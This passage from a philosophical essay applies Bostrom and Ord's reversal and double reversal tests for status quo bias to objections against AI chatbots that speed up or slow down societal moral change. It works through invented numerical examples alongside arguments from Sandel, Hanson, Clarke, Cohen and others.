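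Bostrom and Ord's example of a view that the reversal test challenges comes from *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. The report expressed many qualms about using medicine to extend healthy life. It added that if too long a life might lose some of its worth, perhaps people already lived too long and should, if they could, give up some of the years gained over the past century. The Council would not favour that, but it also denied that the present average lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject.

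Essentially the same test goes back at least to March 2003, three years before Bostrom and Ord published the reversal test. The President's Council on Bioethics was discussing a staff paper on how longer lives might harm people and society, for example through weaker commitments, less urgency, fewer children and slower innovation. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher on the Council, asked why an average lifespan of 78 years should be just right for the virtues the paper praised, when the average had been 48 a century earlier. Sandel argued that if the approach of death spurs people to achieve things, and people have become slackers, then 58 might be better than 78. If companies and universities need young people in order to innovate, a quicker turnover of generations might help them. He suggested testing every argument in the paper by asking, "wouldn't we do even better to push it backwards?"

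Leon Kass, the chairman, replied that such a question should not stop the Council from thinking about how longer lives would change people, and Sandel agreed that it was not a conclusive argument. Another member, William Hurlbut, compared a life to a symphony, which loses its coherence if the orchestra plays it much too slowly. That may be a reason to fear a drastically longer life, but it does not show that the present lifespan is the right one. When the average lifespan was 48, someone could have used the same comparison to argue against raising it to 78.

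Kass could have given a better reply. Earlier in the meeting, he had pointed out that the gains of the past century came from preventing deaths in infancy and from specific diseases, and that very few people live much longer than anyone did before. So a person can welcome the rise from 48 to 78 and still worry about living to 150. Bostrom and Ord answer that the test applies to the maximum lifespan as well as the average. If the Council thinks that both a shorter and a longer maximum would be worse, they say, it should give a convincing argument for the current one. They are right to make this conditional, because the Council had described "possible problems" with much longer lives but had not said that such lives would be worse on balance.

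### The poisoned water supply

A defender of the present level can still object that change itself is disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord devised a second test, the double reversal test, which uses a story to take these drawbacks into account.

Suppose a hazardous chemical has got into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other water, and it will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to cancel the damage. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. The therapy still works, so if nobody does anything, people will gradually become cleverer than they were before the leak. Should they prevent this by pouring poison into the water or having brain surgery? When Bostrom told this story on the podcast Bioethics Bites, his interviewer readily agreed that people should take the therapy, then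 said that adding poison would be bizarre.

Suppose average intelligence is 100, the poison lowers it by five points, and the therapy raises it by five. The table shows the choices.

| Situation | If nobody intervenes | What would keep the average at 100 | What most people would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water, no therapy | It stays at 100 | Doing nothing | Doing nothing |
| The poison arrives | It falls to 95 | Giving the therapy | Giving the therapy |
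| The poison clears | It rises to 105 | Adding poison or damaging brains | Doing nothing |

"Status quo" can mean the present value of the parameter or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. While the water is clean, both meanings recommend the same thing, so someone who wants to leave intelligence alone doesn't need to know which one she cares about. Once the water is poisoned, they recommend different things. If she cared only about keeping the present value, she would accept the therapy and then add poison when the original poison cleared. If she cared only about not intervening, she would refuse the therapy, let the average fall to 95, and do nothing when the poison cleared. Most people would accept the therapy but not add the poison, and a preference for more intelligence over less produces both answers, while neither rule does.

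The story ends with clean water and an average of 105, the same result the therapy would produce today, without any poison. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who would accept the therapy and would not reverse it later has a strong prima facie case for giving it now, meaning a case that holds unless something outweighs it. This goes further than the simple reversal test, which requires an explanation from the critic but offers no argument that the change would be good. The story also accounts for some explanations that might satisfy the simple test. If cleverer people would need new schoolbooks, or might do something terrible with their cleverness, the same would be true after the water cleared. Someone who still would not hold the average at 100 has judged that the gain outweighs those drawbacks.

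But she might refuse more because poisoning people horrifies her than because she likes an average of 105. It would be fairer to offer her a free and painless way of staying at 100. Many people would probably refuse that too, but their answer is less obvious than it is with poison.

Bostrom and Ord consider another objection, that enhancing people in normal times might set a precedent for further enhancement in a way that responding to a disaster would not. They reply by imagining a series of disasters, each of which leads to a new therapy and then a recovery. With the figures above, the average would rise to 105, then 110, then 115. At what point, they ask, should people refuse the therapy or prevent the recovery? A critic could answer that they should stop at a peak, as a society climbing the invented curve from level 6 should stop at level 9. But the critic would then have to say roughly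 where the peak is and why, and this answer gives no reason to place it at 100.

The test can give a different answer for other parameters, such as height. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, it might make sense to give people growth hormone and then stop once the threat had passed, since nobody would gain from the extra height. Lifespan is more like intelligence. If pollution were about to shorten healthy lives, most people would welcome a treatment that slowed ageing to compensate. Few of them would take up heavy smoking when the air cleared, just to avoid living longer than before.

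Either test is easily confused with a third check, which swaps the status quo and the alternative. *Reversal test*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a woman deciding whether to move to a new city. She imagines that she already lives there and asks herself whether she would move back. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each suggested such a swap for the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked. They proposed asking people not only whether they would plug in, but also whether they would disconnect if they were already plugged in. Both suspected that most people would say no to both questions, and later experiments by Felipe De Brigard and Dan Weijers largely supported them. The swap works for any two options, but the reversal test also needs a third, which changes the status quo in the opposite direction, so it works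 only for a quantity that can go up or down.

### Limits that Bostrom and Ord admit

Even with a suitable quantity, the simple test has less force against large changes. On the invented curve, a society at level 8 is not at a local optimum, because moving up to level 9 would improve it. But moving up four levels would lower its score from 11 to 5, and moving down four would lower it to 6. Someone could therefore be right to reject both changes without believing that level 8 is the best available. They would only have to believe that the curve peaks somewhere between levels 4 and 12, which would not be much of a coincidence. By the same reasoning, a critic of a slight increase in intelligence has more to explain than a critic of a tenfold increase.

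Both tests assess claims about consequences. Someone who believes that altering an embryo's genes wrongs the future child, however well the child's life turns out, is making no claim about the best level of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether duties or rights of this kind exist, and say their tests can check such an argument only to the extent that it also relies on consequences.

Objections about equality concern consequences, and the simple test gives mixed results on them. Suppose only the wealthy could afford enhancement, and a critic objects that it would widen the gap between them and everyone else. Bostrom and Ord ask whether society would be better off if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage, which would narrow the gap. A critic who says no judges that equality matters less than intelligence in this case, and must explain why the balance should change when the wealthy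 become cleverer. The question doesn't work for people of average welfare. Making one of them better or worse off would create inequality, so they are at a local optimum as far as equality is concerned.

Bostrom acknowledged on Bioethics Bites that he does not know exactly why people have status quo bias, and said he would be much more confident in these arguments if he did. This matters because an instinct to leave things alone might have helped people avoid dangers they could not foresee. If so, a feeling that a change will end badly might deserve some weight even when the person cannot explain it.

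### Control over future generations

Some objections that sound like matters of duty are partly about how much of something there should be. Critics of genetic engineering often say that it would give the living too much control over people who are not yet born. Bostrom and Ord ask whether less control than we have now would be better. Parents already influence what their children will be like by choosing a partner, deciding when to conceive, screening embryos, eating well or badly during pregnancy, and bringing the children up. A critic who wants parents to have neither more influence nor less has to explain why the present amount is best.

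Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, seems to want parents to shape their children less than they do now. He thinks parents should be open to what they did not choose in a child, and he objects to genetic enhancement because it expresses a drive for mastery. He agrees with its defenders that designing a child's genes is similar in spirit to the private tutoring, sports training and exam preparation that ambitious parents already pay for. The defenders use this similarity to argue for permitting genetic enhancement, but Sandel treats it as a reason to worry about the tutoring.

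Bostrom and Ord say that Sandel's view "may pass" the reversal test. He does not want parental influence to shrink without limit, since he believes parents have a duty to cultivate their children's talents and he approves of medicine that cures their diseases. He must think the best amount of influence is somewhere below the present one. To pass, he doesn't have to say exactly where, as long as he would welcome a small reduction.

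## Would critics also object to AI that slowed moral change?

Some critics complain that AI makes moral views change too fast. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a post about a conversation with the economist, gave a version of this objection that doesn't depend on disliking machines. The commenter wrote that people do not endorse a future in which values drift away from their own, and that the values of human descendants can drift just as those of AI systems can. AI makes the worry urgent because it greatly speeds up all change.

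A rate of change can go up or down, so the reversal test applies to it. As an invented example, suppose that 40 percent of adults in some country think it acceptable to cut off a parent who makes you unhappy, and that without AI this share rises by one percentage point a year. Suppose also that chatbots could raise that rate to two points a year or lower it to half a point. After 20 years, support would stand at 60 percent without AI, 80 percent with the faster change and 50 percent with the slower. Whether AI could slow a real society's moral change is uncertain, since the main evidence is the mathematical model by Qiu and colleagues, but the test requires only that people can imagine it.

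If someone asks a critic whether she would like AI to slow moral change, she may say no because she doesn't want machines to influence anyone's morals at any speed. It is fairer to ask about the rate first. Would it be better or worse if support for the norm rose by half a point a year instead of one, with no AI involved?

### Four critics

The table gives the answers of four imaginary critics, each comparing the two other rates with the present one.

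| What the critic wants | Two points a year | Half a point a year | Must she explain why the present rate is best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral change | Worse | Better | No |
| Slower change | Worse | Better | No |
| Faster change | Better | Worse | No |
| Neither AI system | Worse | Worse | Yes |

A critic who wants no moral change at all would still prefer a rate of half a point a year to one point, so she is not defending the present rate. Her problem is how to stop the change. The philosopher Rini (2015) writes that we know moral change will happen, although we cannot know which attitudes will change, and asks whether we should try to stop it or even control it. Parents and schools already have some control over children's moral attitudes, and Rini expects new technologies, eventually including gene editing, to give people far more. To hold the rate at zero, someone would have to exert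 a great deal of this control over every new generation. Wanting that fits poorly with disliking AI because it shapes people's values.

A traditionalist who wants slower change easily passes the test. She may think that families need more time to find out what happens when people cut off their parents. She doesn't have to say which rate would be ideal, just as Sandel didn't have to name the ideal amount of parental influence. Her position would look suspicious only if she rejected a slower rate she could have. Maginnis would presumably welcome a slower drift away from biblical morals, though he might still not want a chatbot to slow it. In that case he passes the test on speed but still objects, separately, to moral counsel from machines.

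A critic who wants faster moral change may object to AI because she fears, as Zuckerman does, that it will keep present values in place. The Conversation's *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research* gives a reason to want faster change. Past societies made catastrophic moral mistakes, such as endorsing slavery, so ours has probably made some too. If people lived much longer, those whose views formed a century ago would stay in power and delay the correction of such mistakes. AI that slowed moral change could cause a similar delay.

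But she may be too optimistic about change. *Progress bias versus status quo bias* (Hofmann, 2020) uses the term "progress bias" for the various things that make people too optimistic about science and technology. Hofmann thinks they may be as strong as status quo bias and proposes a separate test for them. Someone with a similar bias about morals might prefer two points a year to one, then four to two, and she would pass the reversal test every time. Asking her at what rate she would want to stop, and why, would reveal more.

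Only a critic who objects to both AI systems has to explain why the present rate is better than a faster or a slower one. Bostrom and Ord discuss several such explanations for other quantities. One is the cost of switching. They say few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but the United States may still be right not to adopt it because the change would be so expensive. Moral change is disruptive too, since legislators have to rewrite laws and relatives fall out with one another. But there is less of this disruption at half a point a year than at one, which is a reason to welcome the slower rate. To reject both rates, the critic would have to identify disruption caused by altering the pace itself. That disruption is probably small, because hardly anyone plans their life around the present pace of moral change.

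She might argue instead that a long process of trial and error has settled on the present rate. Bostrom and Ord accept an argument like this for the size of the human heart relative to the body, because natural selection would have weeded out a much worse ratio. They accept it only if the quantity does the same job now as it did in prehistory, the trade-offs are the same, evolution had enough time to find the best value, and what helped people to reproduce also helps them to live well. The rate of moral change is unlikely to meet these conditions. Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that the rate of cultural change over the past 100,000 years has roughly tracked the rate of technological and economic change. If he is right, today's rate is recent, and trial and error has had little time to test it.

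A more promising explanation is that faster change corrects moral mistakes sooner, while slower change gives people time to notice new ones. Suppose that change at *r* points a year does 5*r* units of good by correcting mistakes and 2*r*² units of harm through haste. The net value is 3 at the current rate of one point a year, and 2 if AI either halves or doubles that rate. A critic who believes these figures is right to object to both AI systems. But the best rate is then 1.25 points a year, so she should welcome AI that speeds change up slightly. If she also rejects small changes in the rate, such as to 0.9 and 1.1 points a year, she has to explain why the best rate is so close to the current one.

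A commenter on *Against immortality* breaks the question of lifespan into similar small steps. One button would give everybody an extra year of youthful life, and another would take away a year of old age. If each press added only one year, society could observe the effects and adjust before the next press.

The same two buttons could raise or lower the rate of moral change by a tenth of a point a year, but the effects would be much harder to detect. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and an extra tenth of a point a year would take 30 years to add up to that much. A critic who would press neither button still has to explain why, but her opponents could not quickly prove her wrong by pressing one.

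### Present values, the present rate and change without AI

In Bostrom and Ord's story of the poisoned water, people could try to preserve either the present level of intelligence or the level that would result if nobody intervened. Moral views complicate this because they are already changing. In the example, "the status quo" could mean three things.

| Meaning of "the status quo" | How to preserve it | Effect of AI that speeds change | Effect of AI that slows change |
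|---|---|---|---|
| Present values | Hold support at 40 percent | Moves society away from it faster | Keeps society closer to it |
| The present rate | Let support rise by one point a year | Disturbs it | Disturbs it |
| Change without AI | Keep AI out, whatever the rate | Disturbs it | Disturbs it |

People attached to present values should welcome AI that slows moral change, so this attachment cannot explain why someone objects both to that AI and to AI that speeds change up. It may explain the traditionalist's view, however. She passed the test on the rate of change, but the test also applies to the level of support for the norm, which is now 40 percent. If she would prefer 39 percent to 41, she probably thinks the norm is wrong, and she objects to the direction of change. If she thinks both would be worse than 40, she has to explain why the present level is best.

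Someone who objects to both AI systems may want to keep the present rate of moral change, or may want change to happen without AI. Either preference would explain her objections in the example, but a different case could distinguish them. Suppose the rate is about to fall from one point a year to half a point for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI could prevent the fall. She would accept the help if she wanted to keep the present rate, but refuse it if she wanted only change without AI, which would show that speed was not her main concern.

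It is also hard to know how fast moral views would now change without AI. Many people already discuss moral questions with chatbots, so the present rate includes whatever effect this has had. If chatbots had already raised the rate from 0.8 to 1 point a year, a critic who defended the present rate would be defending some of AI's influence.

Hanson gives another reason not to treat change without AI as fixed. He expects technological and economic change to become more than 50 times faster within the next century or so. If culture keeps pace, he argues, our descendants will soon have very different values even without AI. He concludes that people who fear AI mostly fear the future. In the example, a fiftyfold speedup would take support for the norm from 40 to 90 percent in one year. A critic who finds two points a year too fast should worry far more about that, and she might want AI to slow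 the change.

The forecast is speculative. Even if culture has roughly kept up with technology so far, it may not at 50 times the speed, because people can take years to change their minds and generations take decades to replace one another. Hanson's argument still gives critics reason to explain why they fear change from AI more than change from people. He reports that most people who responded to him worried far more about AI with different values than about humans with different values, but could say little about why.

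*Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs Hanson's reasoning. People think that future AI systems are more likely than future humans to kill everyone and seize property, or to pursue values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims and infers that the greater fear of AI is an arbitrary preference for one's own group. This inference depends almost entirely on whether his denials are true. One reader told Hanson that he and his friends very much welcome new technologies in general but think AI could wipe out humanity. A person can fear that disaster without caring how fast values change.

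A critic of AI moral influence could defend her preference for change without AI in a similar way. She might accept two points a year if it comes from people arguing with one another but not if it comes from chatbots, and then explain what is worse about the chatbots. If she can't, she may simply be treating a world without AI as the default.

The critic could borrow a procedure from *OMIT the Action* (2026), which measures omission bias in AI models' answers to moral dilemmas. A model first gives a tentative answer. Before giving a final one, it answers afresh for the same situation with the default reversed, so that what used to happen automatically now takes a decision. The critic could likewise imagine that people had always talked to chatbots and that moral views had always moved at two points a year. If she would then vote to remove the chatbots and lower the rate to one point a year,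 she probably has some reason for her view other than a preference for the default.

### The double reversal test in both directions

The double reversal test can help show which of these a person cares about. For simplicity, suppose that one kind of chatbot doubles whatever the rate of moral change would otherwise be, another halves it, and each stays in use until someone removes it. The two stories that follow are invented.

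Suppose an unusually large generation grew up when hardly anyone thought it acceptable to cut off a parent. Its members keep their jobs and public offices into very old age, which slows change from one point a year to half a point. People then introduce chatbots that restore the rate to one. Decades later, the old generation retires, and the rate will rise to two unless people remove the chatbots. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, someone who would introduce the chatbots and still keep them after that generation retires has a strong prima facie reason to favor speeding up moral change today.

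In the other story, television dramas about miserable families become hugely popular, and the rate of change doubles to two points a year. People introduce chatbots that slow change, and the rate returns to one. The dramas then go out of fashion, and the rate is about to fall to half a point. Someone who would introduce these chatbots and later keep them has an equally strong prima facie case for slowing moral change today.

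A person who supports countering the outside disturbance in both stories, but opposes interfering again once it has passed, is not ranking the rates consistently. These answers are easy to give, because the first intervention sounds sensible and the second sounds meddlesome. In the story about the old generation, she therefore prefers one point a year to half a point, and two points to one. In the story about the dramas, she prefers one point to two, and half a point to one. This means she ranks two points above half a point in the first story and below it in the second.

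Bostrom and Ord's test does not produce this contradiction by itself, because each conclusion depends on the person's answers. But the contradiction shows that one story may not be enough to tell why someone accepts an intervention and later leaves it alone. She may like where it leads, or she may have a general habit of repairing damage and then not interfering. In all of Bostrom and Ord's own examples, the outside factor threatens to lower intelligence, healthy lifespan or height.

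Their argument about intelligence still holds when the change is reversed. If a harmless mineral in the water would make everyone slightly cleverer, few people would take a drug to prevent it. Most people would offset a loss of intelligence but not a gain, so they seem to prefer more intelligence to less. We can't assume the same pattern for moral change, so we need to ask about both directions.

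The combined answers distinguish five attitudes.

| Attitude | Use AI to offset a slowdown? | Remove it afterwards? | Use AI to offset a speed-up? | Remove it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers faster change | Yes | No | No | – |
| Prefers slower change | No | – | Yes | No |
| Prefers the present rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prefers change without AI | No | – | No | – |
| Repairs, then leaves things alone | Yes | No | Yes | No |

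A person who prefers the present rate is consistent, like the people in Bostrom and Ord's height example who stop taking growth hormone once the threat has passed. The double reversal test gives her no reason to change her mind, but under the simple test she still has to explain what is so good about one point a year.

In one respect, chatbots make a better example than gene therapy. People could remove or retrain a chatbot without hurting anyone, so horror at poisoning people would not influence their answer. Their choice to keep it would therefore be better evidence of which rate of moral change they preferred.

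In another respect, chatbots suit the test less well than the therapy in Bostrom and Ord's example. Bostrom and Ord consider that people might get used to the therapy while the poison was still hiding the therapy's effects, and they think this would hardly matter. But after decades with chatbots that speed moral change, people would judge the chatbots by values the chatbots had helped to form, so their approval would be poor evidence that the change was good. The test therefore has to rely on what people think now about the imagined future, not on what people in that future would say.

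The answers may also depend on what has altered the rate. The poison in Bostrom and Ord's story injures people, but the old generation might be slowing moral change by keeping younger people out of public debate, or because it has learned from long experience how badly some people regret cutting off their parents. Someone could reasonably want chatbots to counter the effect of the exclusion but not the effect of the experience, even though both reduce the rate to half a point. That person would care more about how people form their moral views than about how quickly those views change.

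### Is moral change a single quantity?

Clarke (2020), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. The test may not work well for moral change as a whole, because it is unclear what a higher or lower rate would mean. For example, public opinion in a country may change on same-sex marriage within a generation but hardly move on the death penalty.

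Bostrom and Ord treated intelligence as one thing for simplicity, but said that their argument could be applied separately to memory, verbal fluency or other abilities. In the same way, a questioner can ask about one moral norm at a time. This makes the rate of change precise, but it makes speed harder to separate from direction, because if growth in support for a norm keeps slowing from half a point a year, it reaches zero and then support falls. A traditionalist may want support for cutting off parents to grow slowly and support for a duty to look after them to grow fast. If so, her complaint is not really about speed, since a critic of speed itself should want slow change even toward views that she shares.

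Another option is to average the yearly shifts across many norms, ignoring their direction. This average might matter to a critic who thinks courts, schools and families can absorb only so much change at once. But it doesn't show which norms are moving. A country that moves one point on each of two norms has the same average as one that moves two points on one norm and none on the other, and the consequences could be very different.

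A critic can therefore object to both AI systems without being attached to the status quo. Suppose she cares about two norms, one against cruelty to farm animals and one permitting people to cut off their parents, and that support for each is rising by one point a year. The table gives invented scores for how much better or worse she thinks things would be if AI doubled or halved these rates.

| Norm | Rate doubles | Rate halves |
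|---|---|---|
| Against cruelty to farm animals | +4 | −3 |
| Permitting people to cut off their parents | −6 | +2 |
| Both together | −2 | −1 |

She rejects AI that doubles both rates and AI that halves both, yet she would like both rates to change. Doubling the rate for farm animals and halving the rate for parents would score +6. If someone asked her only about moral change in general, she would seem to be defending the present rate.

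Very small changes would still test a critic for status quo bias, because she could not easily object both to slightly speeding up the two norms together and to slightly slowing them down together.

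## When is it reasonable to favour the values we already have?

Someone may think that 40 percent support for cutting off parents is better than either 39 or 41 percent, and be able to explain why. Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that an opponent of higher intelligence could give, based on evolution, the burdens of change, risk, and what we owe people who already exist. They think all four fail for intelligence, but moral values are different enough that the explanations are worth reconsidering.

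### Norms that have lasted

Moral norms can go through something like natural selection. A norm spreads when the families and societies that hold it last longer, win converts or attract imitators. On this argument, the duty to look after one's parents would have died out long ago if societies did better without it. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher describes a related idea from the tradition of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution. Existing arrangements can contain knowledge that is spread over many people and that nobody can easily put into words, so a daughter who sees no point in the duty may not know all the purposes it serves.

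Bostrom and Ord's replies about biology mostly apply to moral norms too. A sweet tooth helped people when calories were scarce, but it harms people who can easily buy food. A duty to take in elderly parents may likewise have mattered more before pensions and hospitals. Selection can also miss an improvement when the intermediate stages are worse than both the starting point and the result. A country that gave up family care before it had pensions would leave old people with neither, even if pensions would eventually have served them well. Traits and norms can also spread without making lives go well. Bostrom and Ord point out that a capacity for plunder and cruelty may have helped our ancestors to reproduce. Similarly, a norm of obedience to kings can spread because it helps kings raise large armies.

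An old norm still deserves some credit, especially if it has survived in many societies under conditions like ours, but the present state of opinion deserves almost none. In the running example, support for cutting off parents rises by a point a year, so 40 percent is only this year's figure. If cultural selection favoured anything, it was the much lower support of earlier centuries. A person who relies on this argument should therefore prefer 39 percent to 41. She passes the reversal test, but her argument supports older values rather than present ones.

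### The cost of changing

Bostrom and Ord expect higher intelligence to bring some friction, for instance between enhanced children and their ordinary parents. They reply that society would go through this friction only once, while the benefits would be permanent. Some parents already raise children who are cleverer than they are, and hardly anyone thinks those children should have been less intelligent.

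Moral change causes friction of the same sort, but its benefits may not be permanent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shift in views about parents does a country 20 units of harm through quarrels and rewritten laws, and then yields one unit of good a year. The good equals the harm after 20 years. If views change again after ten years, the country has lost 20 units and gained ten. Greater intelligence is useful whatever people later want, whereas a moral view can go out of favour as quickly as it came in. Transition costs are thus a fair objection to chatbots that push people one way this year and another way after the next update.

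These costs give less support to someone who defends exactly 40 percent. A shift of one percentage point would break up few families, and she would need to show that even this small cost exceeds any benefit. Bostrom and Ord add that people weigh such costs by intuition, so status quo bias can affect this judgement too.

### The chance of something much worse

Bostrom and Ord also imagine a society that is probably not at a local optimum but isn't sure which direction would be an improvement. A small change might improve things a little or make them much worse. Suppose moving from 40 to 41 percent has a 90 percent chance of doing 2 units of good and a 10 percent chance of doing 30 units of harm. On average, the move does 1.2 units of net harm. If moving to 39 percent carries similar odds, a critic can sensibly reject both changes without believing that 40 is best.

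She does have to explain why the odds are so lopsided. Bostrom and Ord note that uncertainty by itself favours neither side, because the surprises might be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as clever as we are. The tribe could hardly have foreseen literature, music or humour. Moral change can bring unforeseen benefits too. A plantation owner in 1750 could easily have listed what he would lose if slavery ended, but he could not have predicted what the freed people and their descendants would write and invent.

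Bostrom and Ord have another reply for readers who care much more about avoiding disaster than about unexpected gains. Greater intelligence would help people deal with pandemics and with dangers that nobody yet understands, so it might lower the total risk. This reply doesn't work for moral values. Greater intelligence would probably make a population better at noticing mistakes of any kind, but a change in values could make it better or worse. For example, people would catch more errors if they became more tolerant of dissent but fewer if they became more deferential, and they might then fail to notice that their deference was a mistake.

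Risk is therefore a better reason for caution about moral change than about changes in intelligence, but it doesn't always justify keeping present values. If those values contain a serious mistake, as the values of past societies did, keeping them is also dangerous. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, for example, a group can lock in to a false answer that was popular all along. The critic has to compare the risk of changing values with the risk of keeping them, and familiarity doesn't make the second risk smaller.

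### What existing people are owed

On some moral views, our duty is to benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. Such a view gives us no reason to replace ourselves with happier people, and perhaps none to turn ourselves into radically different ones. Bostrom and Ord reply that a modest rise in intelligence would benefit the person who receives it. As for larger changes, they note that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

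A modest change in someone's values does not replace her with another person either, but it is harder to say whether the change benefits her. Intelligence helps her get most of the things she wants, while a change in values alters what she wants. By the daughter's old values, breaking off contact with her mother was a betrayal, and by her new values it was an escape. The comparison with children doesn't settle which values to judge the change by, since adults judge their own growing up by their adult values.

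Nebel defends giving some weight to a person's current standpoint. He asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. He loves philosophy and has little athletic ambition, and he thinks these attitudes can legitimately affect the answer. But he agrees that people who live under domination sometimes come to prefer it, and that such a preference is a poor guide to what is good for them. So the daughter's sense of duty deserves some weight, unless she has it only because her mother bullied her into it. A chatbot that hears only one side of the quarrel can't easily tell whether that happened.

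This protects individuals against changes that would be bad for them. It does little to protect a society's values over the long run, because people born 30 years from now will never have held today's values and will lose nothing when those values disappear.

### Attempts that backfire

A critic may agree that a different value would be better and still oppose trying to reach it. Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook this answer. People can only attempt to change a parameter, and an attempt can backfire, meaning it fails and leaves things worse than before.

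He therefore rewords the test so that it concerns attempts. Roughly, if someone thinks that trying to raise a parameter would have bad consequences overall, and that trying to lower it would too, she should explain why neither attempt is likely to improve our position. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. She no longer has to show that the present value is a local optimum. Suppose an attempt to shift opinion has a 60 percent chance of succeeding, which does 5 units of good, and a 40 percent chance of backfiring, which does 10 units of harm. On average, the attempt does one unit of harm. If the same is true of an attempt in the opposite direction, she has passed the test, even if she would accept either change were it certain to succeed.

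Chatbots sometimes push people in the opposite direction from the one intended, as happened with some participants in the experiment by Wise and colleagues. On average, however, the slanted chatbots in that experiment and the two models in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* moved people as intended. A critic who bases an objection on backfiring needs evidence that the failures do more harm than the successes do good, or that the successes lead to harm later. No study has followed people for long enough to provide that evidence.

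Clarke's answer also fits a deliberate campaign better than it fits ordinary use. A government that considers using chatbots to make its citizens kinder can decide not to try. But when a user asks a chatbot "do I owe her", any reply may influence the user, even a refusal, which they may take as a sign that the question has no good answer. The company that runs the chatbot can make the reply less forceful, but it can't choose to have no effect.

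### Disputes about risk, and who has to explain

Clarke thinks the reversal test is pointless when a dispute comes from rival intuitions about risk. Two people might agree about every known effect of a technology, but only one might feel that it is likely to end in disaster. If the optimist asks the pessimist to explain why change in either direction is bad, she will say that both are dangerous. He will find that explanation inadequate because he doesn't share her intuition, so their disagreement will remain unresolved.

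Disagreement about AI moral influence is partly disagreement about risk. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves someone's judgements, how long the effect lasts and whether people notice it. If a critic rejects a change in either direction because she expects large effects, evidence could show that she is wrong. Nobody can yet measure the chance that a society will lock in bad values over a century, so disagreement about that will probably remain after the test. Even then, it can be worth asking the question once. Someone who began by complaining about speed may find that she fears an irreversible mistake, and the two sides can then argue about how to make mistakes easier to reverse. Other objections are hardly about risk. Maginnis, for example, would presumably keep his objection even if he were certain of the outcome.

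Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, denies that the critic owes any explanation. In a 2007 critique of speculation about enhancement, he pointed out that people who want action on global warming have to show that the danger is real. He complained that Bostrom and Ord excuse enthusiasts for a hypothetical technology from this duty and make the doubters justify themselves. He also accused them of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing enhancement.

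The accusation is unfair to the simple test, since Bostrom and Ord accept explanations from risk and transition costs that don't require the present to be best. The complaint about the burden of proof is strong against speculative technologies, and it keeps some force against the imagined AI that slows a whole society's moral change. It is weaker against chatbots that change moral judgements, because these already exist. Christian Weidemann's 2009 chapter on the burden of proof in applied ethics set out to uncover other biases along with status quo bias. That broader aim is fair here, because supporters of AI moral influence who demand an explanation from its critics have not yet explained their own optimism.

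### An analogy from genetics

Bostrom and Ord's argument works best for one quantity at a time, but moral outlooks involve many questions at once. The geneticist Ronald Fisher's model of how organisms evolve suggests how much this matters. Applying it to moral outlooks is only an analogy, and it assumes that there is one best outlook and that it makes sense to speak of distances between outlooks.

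We can model a society's outlook as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each moral question, at a distance *d* from the best point. A step of size *r* in a random direction helps if it brings the society closer to the best point. When *n* is large, the probability of this is about 1 − Φ(*r*√*n*/(2*d*)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. A larger step is riskier because most of a random step goes sideways, which takes the society away from the best point, and the longer the step, the less likely any movement in the right direction is to make up for this.

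The table uses *n* = 100 and *d* = 1. The last column gives the chance that a step and its exact opposite would both make things worse. They can never both help, so this chance is one minus twice the chance in the middle column.

| Size of step | Chance that it helps | Chance that it and its opposite both do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 95% |

A critic who rejects both a random step of 0.4 and its opposite would almost always be right, although her society is far from the best outlook. If there were only one moral question, she would always be wrong, because one of the two steps would bring the society closer to that outlook. So when a proposal would change many values at once, rejecting both the change and its reverse is weak evidence of status quo bias. If the steps are very small, the evidence is strong again, however many questions there are.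 The model supports taking small steps without giving any reason to think that the present outlook is the best.

People who argue about morality do not step at random. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about genetic engineers, who can start with a goal and work out which changes would achieve it, whereas evolution cannot. In the model, having some aim makes a step much more likely to help. A step of 0.4 helps whenever more than a fifth of its length points toward the best outlook. For random steps, that share averages zero and usually lies within about a tenth of zero. If good arguments raised the average to three-tenths, with the same spread, the step would help about 84 percent of the time instead of 2 percent.

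But whether a chatbot's influence leads people towards the best outlook depends on its advice. In the experiment by Landes and colleagues, a recommendation influenced people as much without reasons as with good ones. If that is typical, users' own reasoning does little to determine where the influence leads them, and much depends on what the chatbot's makers trained it to recommend. A chatbot trained to please its users may give advice that bears little relation to the best outlook, and one trained to serve someone's interests could lead people away from it.

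### Keeping a good thing when a better one is on offer

The reasons for caution so far concern what might go wrong. The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered one that would apply even if nothing did. Cohen was not a political conservative, but in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) he defends a bias in favour of "retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. Danaher illustrates the idea with a man who loves his dog, Fido. Somebody offers him another dog, Rex, on the condition that he give up Fido. He believes that he and Rex would have an even deeper bond. Many people in his place would still keep Fido.

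Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's main argument. If you happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you treat the first as if it mattered only for the amount of beauty it adds to the world. Cohen thinks we should care about the statue itself. A sufficiently better replacement can still outweigh his bias towards keeping the valuable things that already exist.

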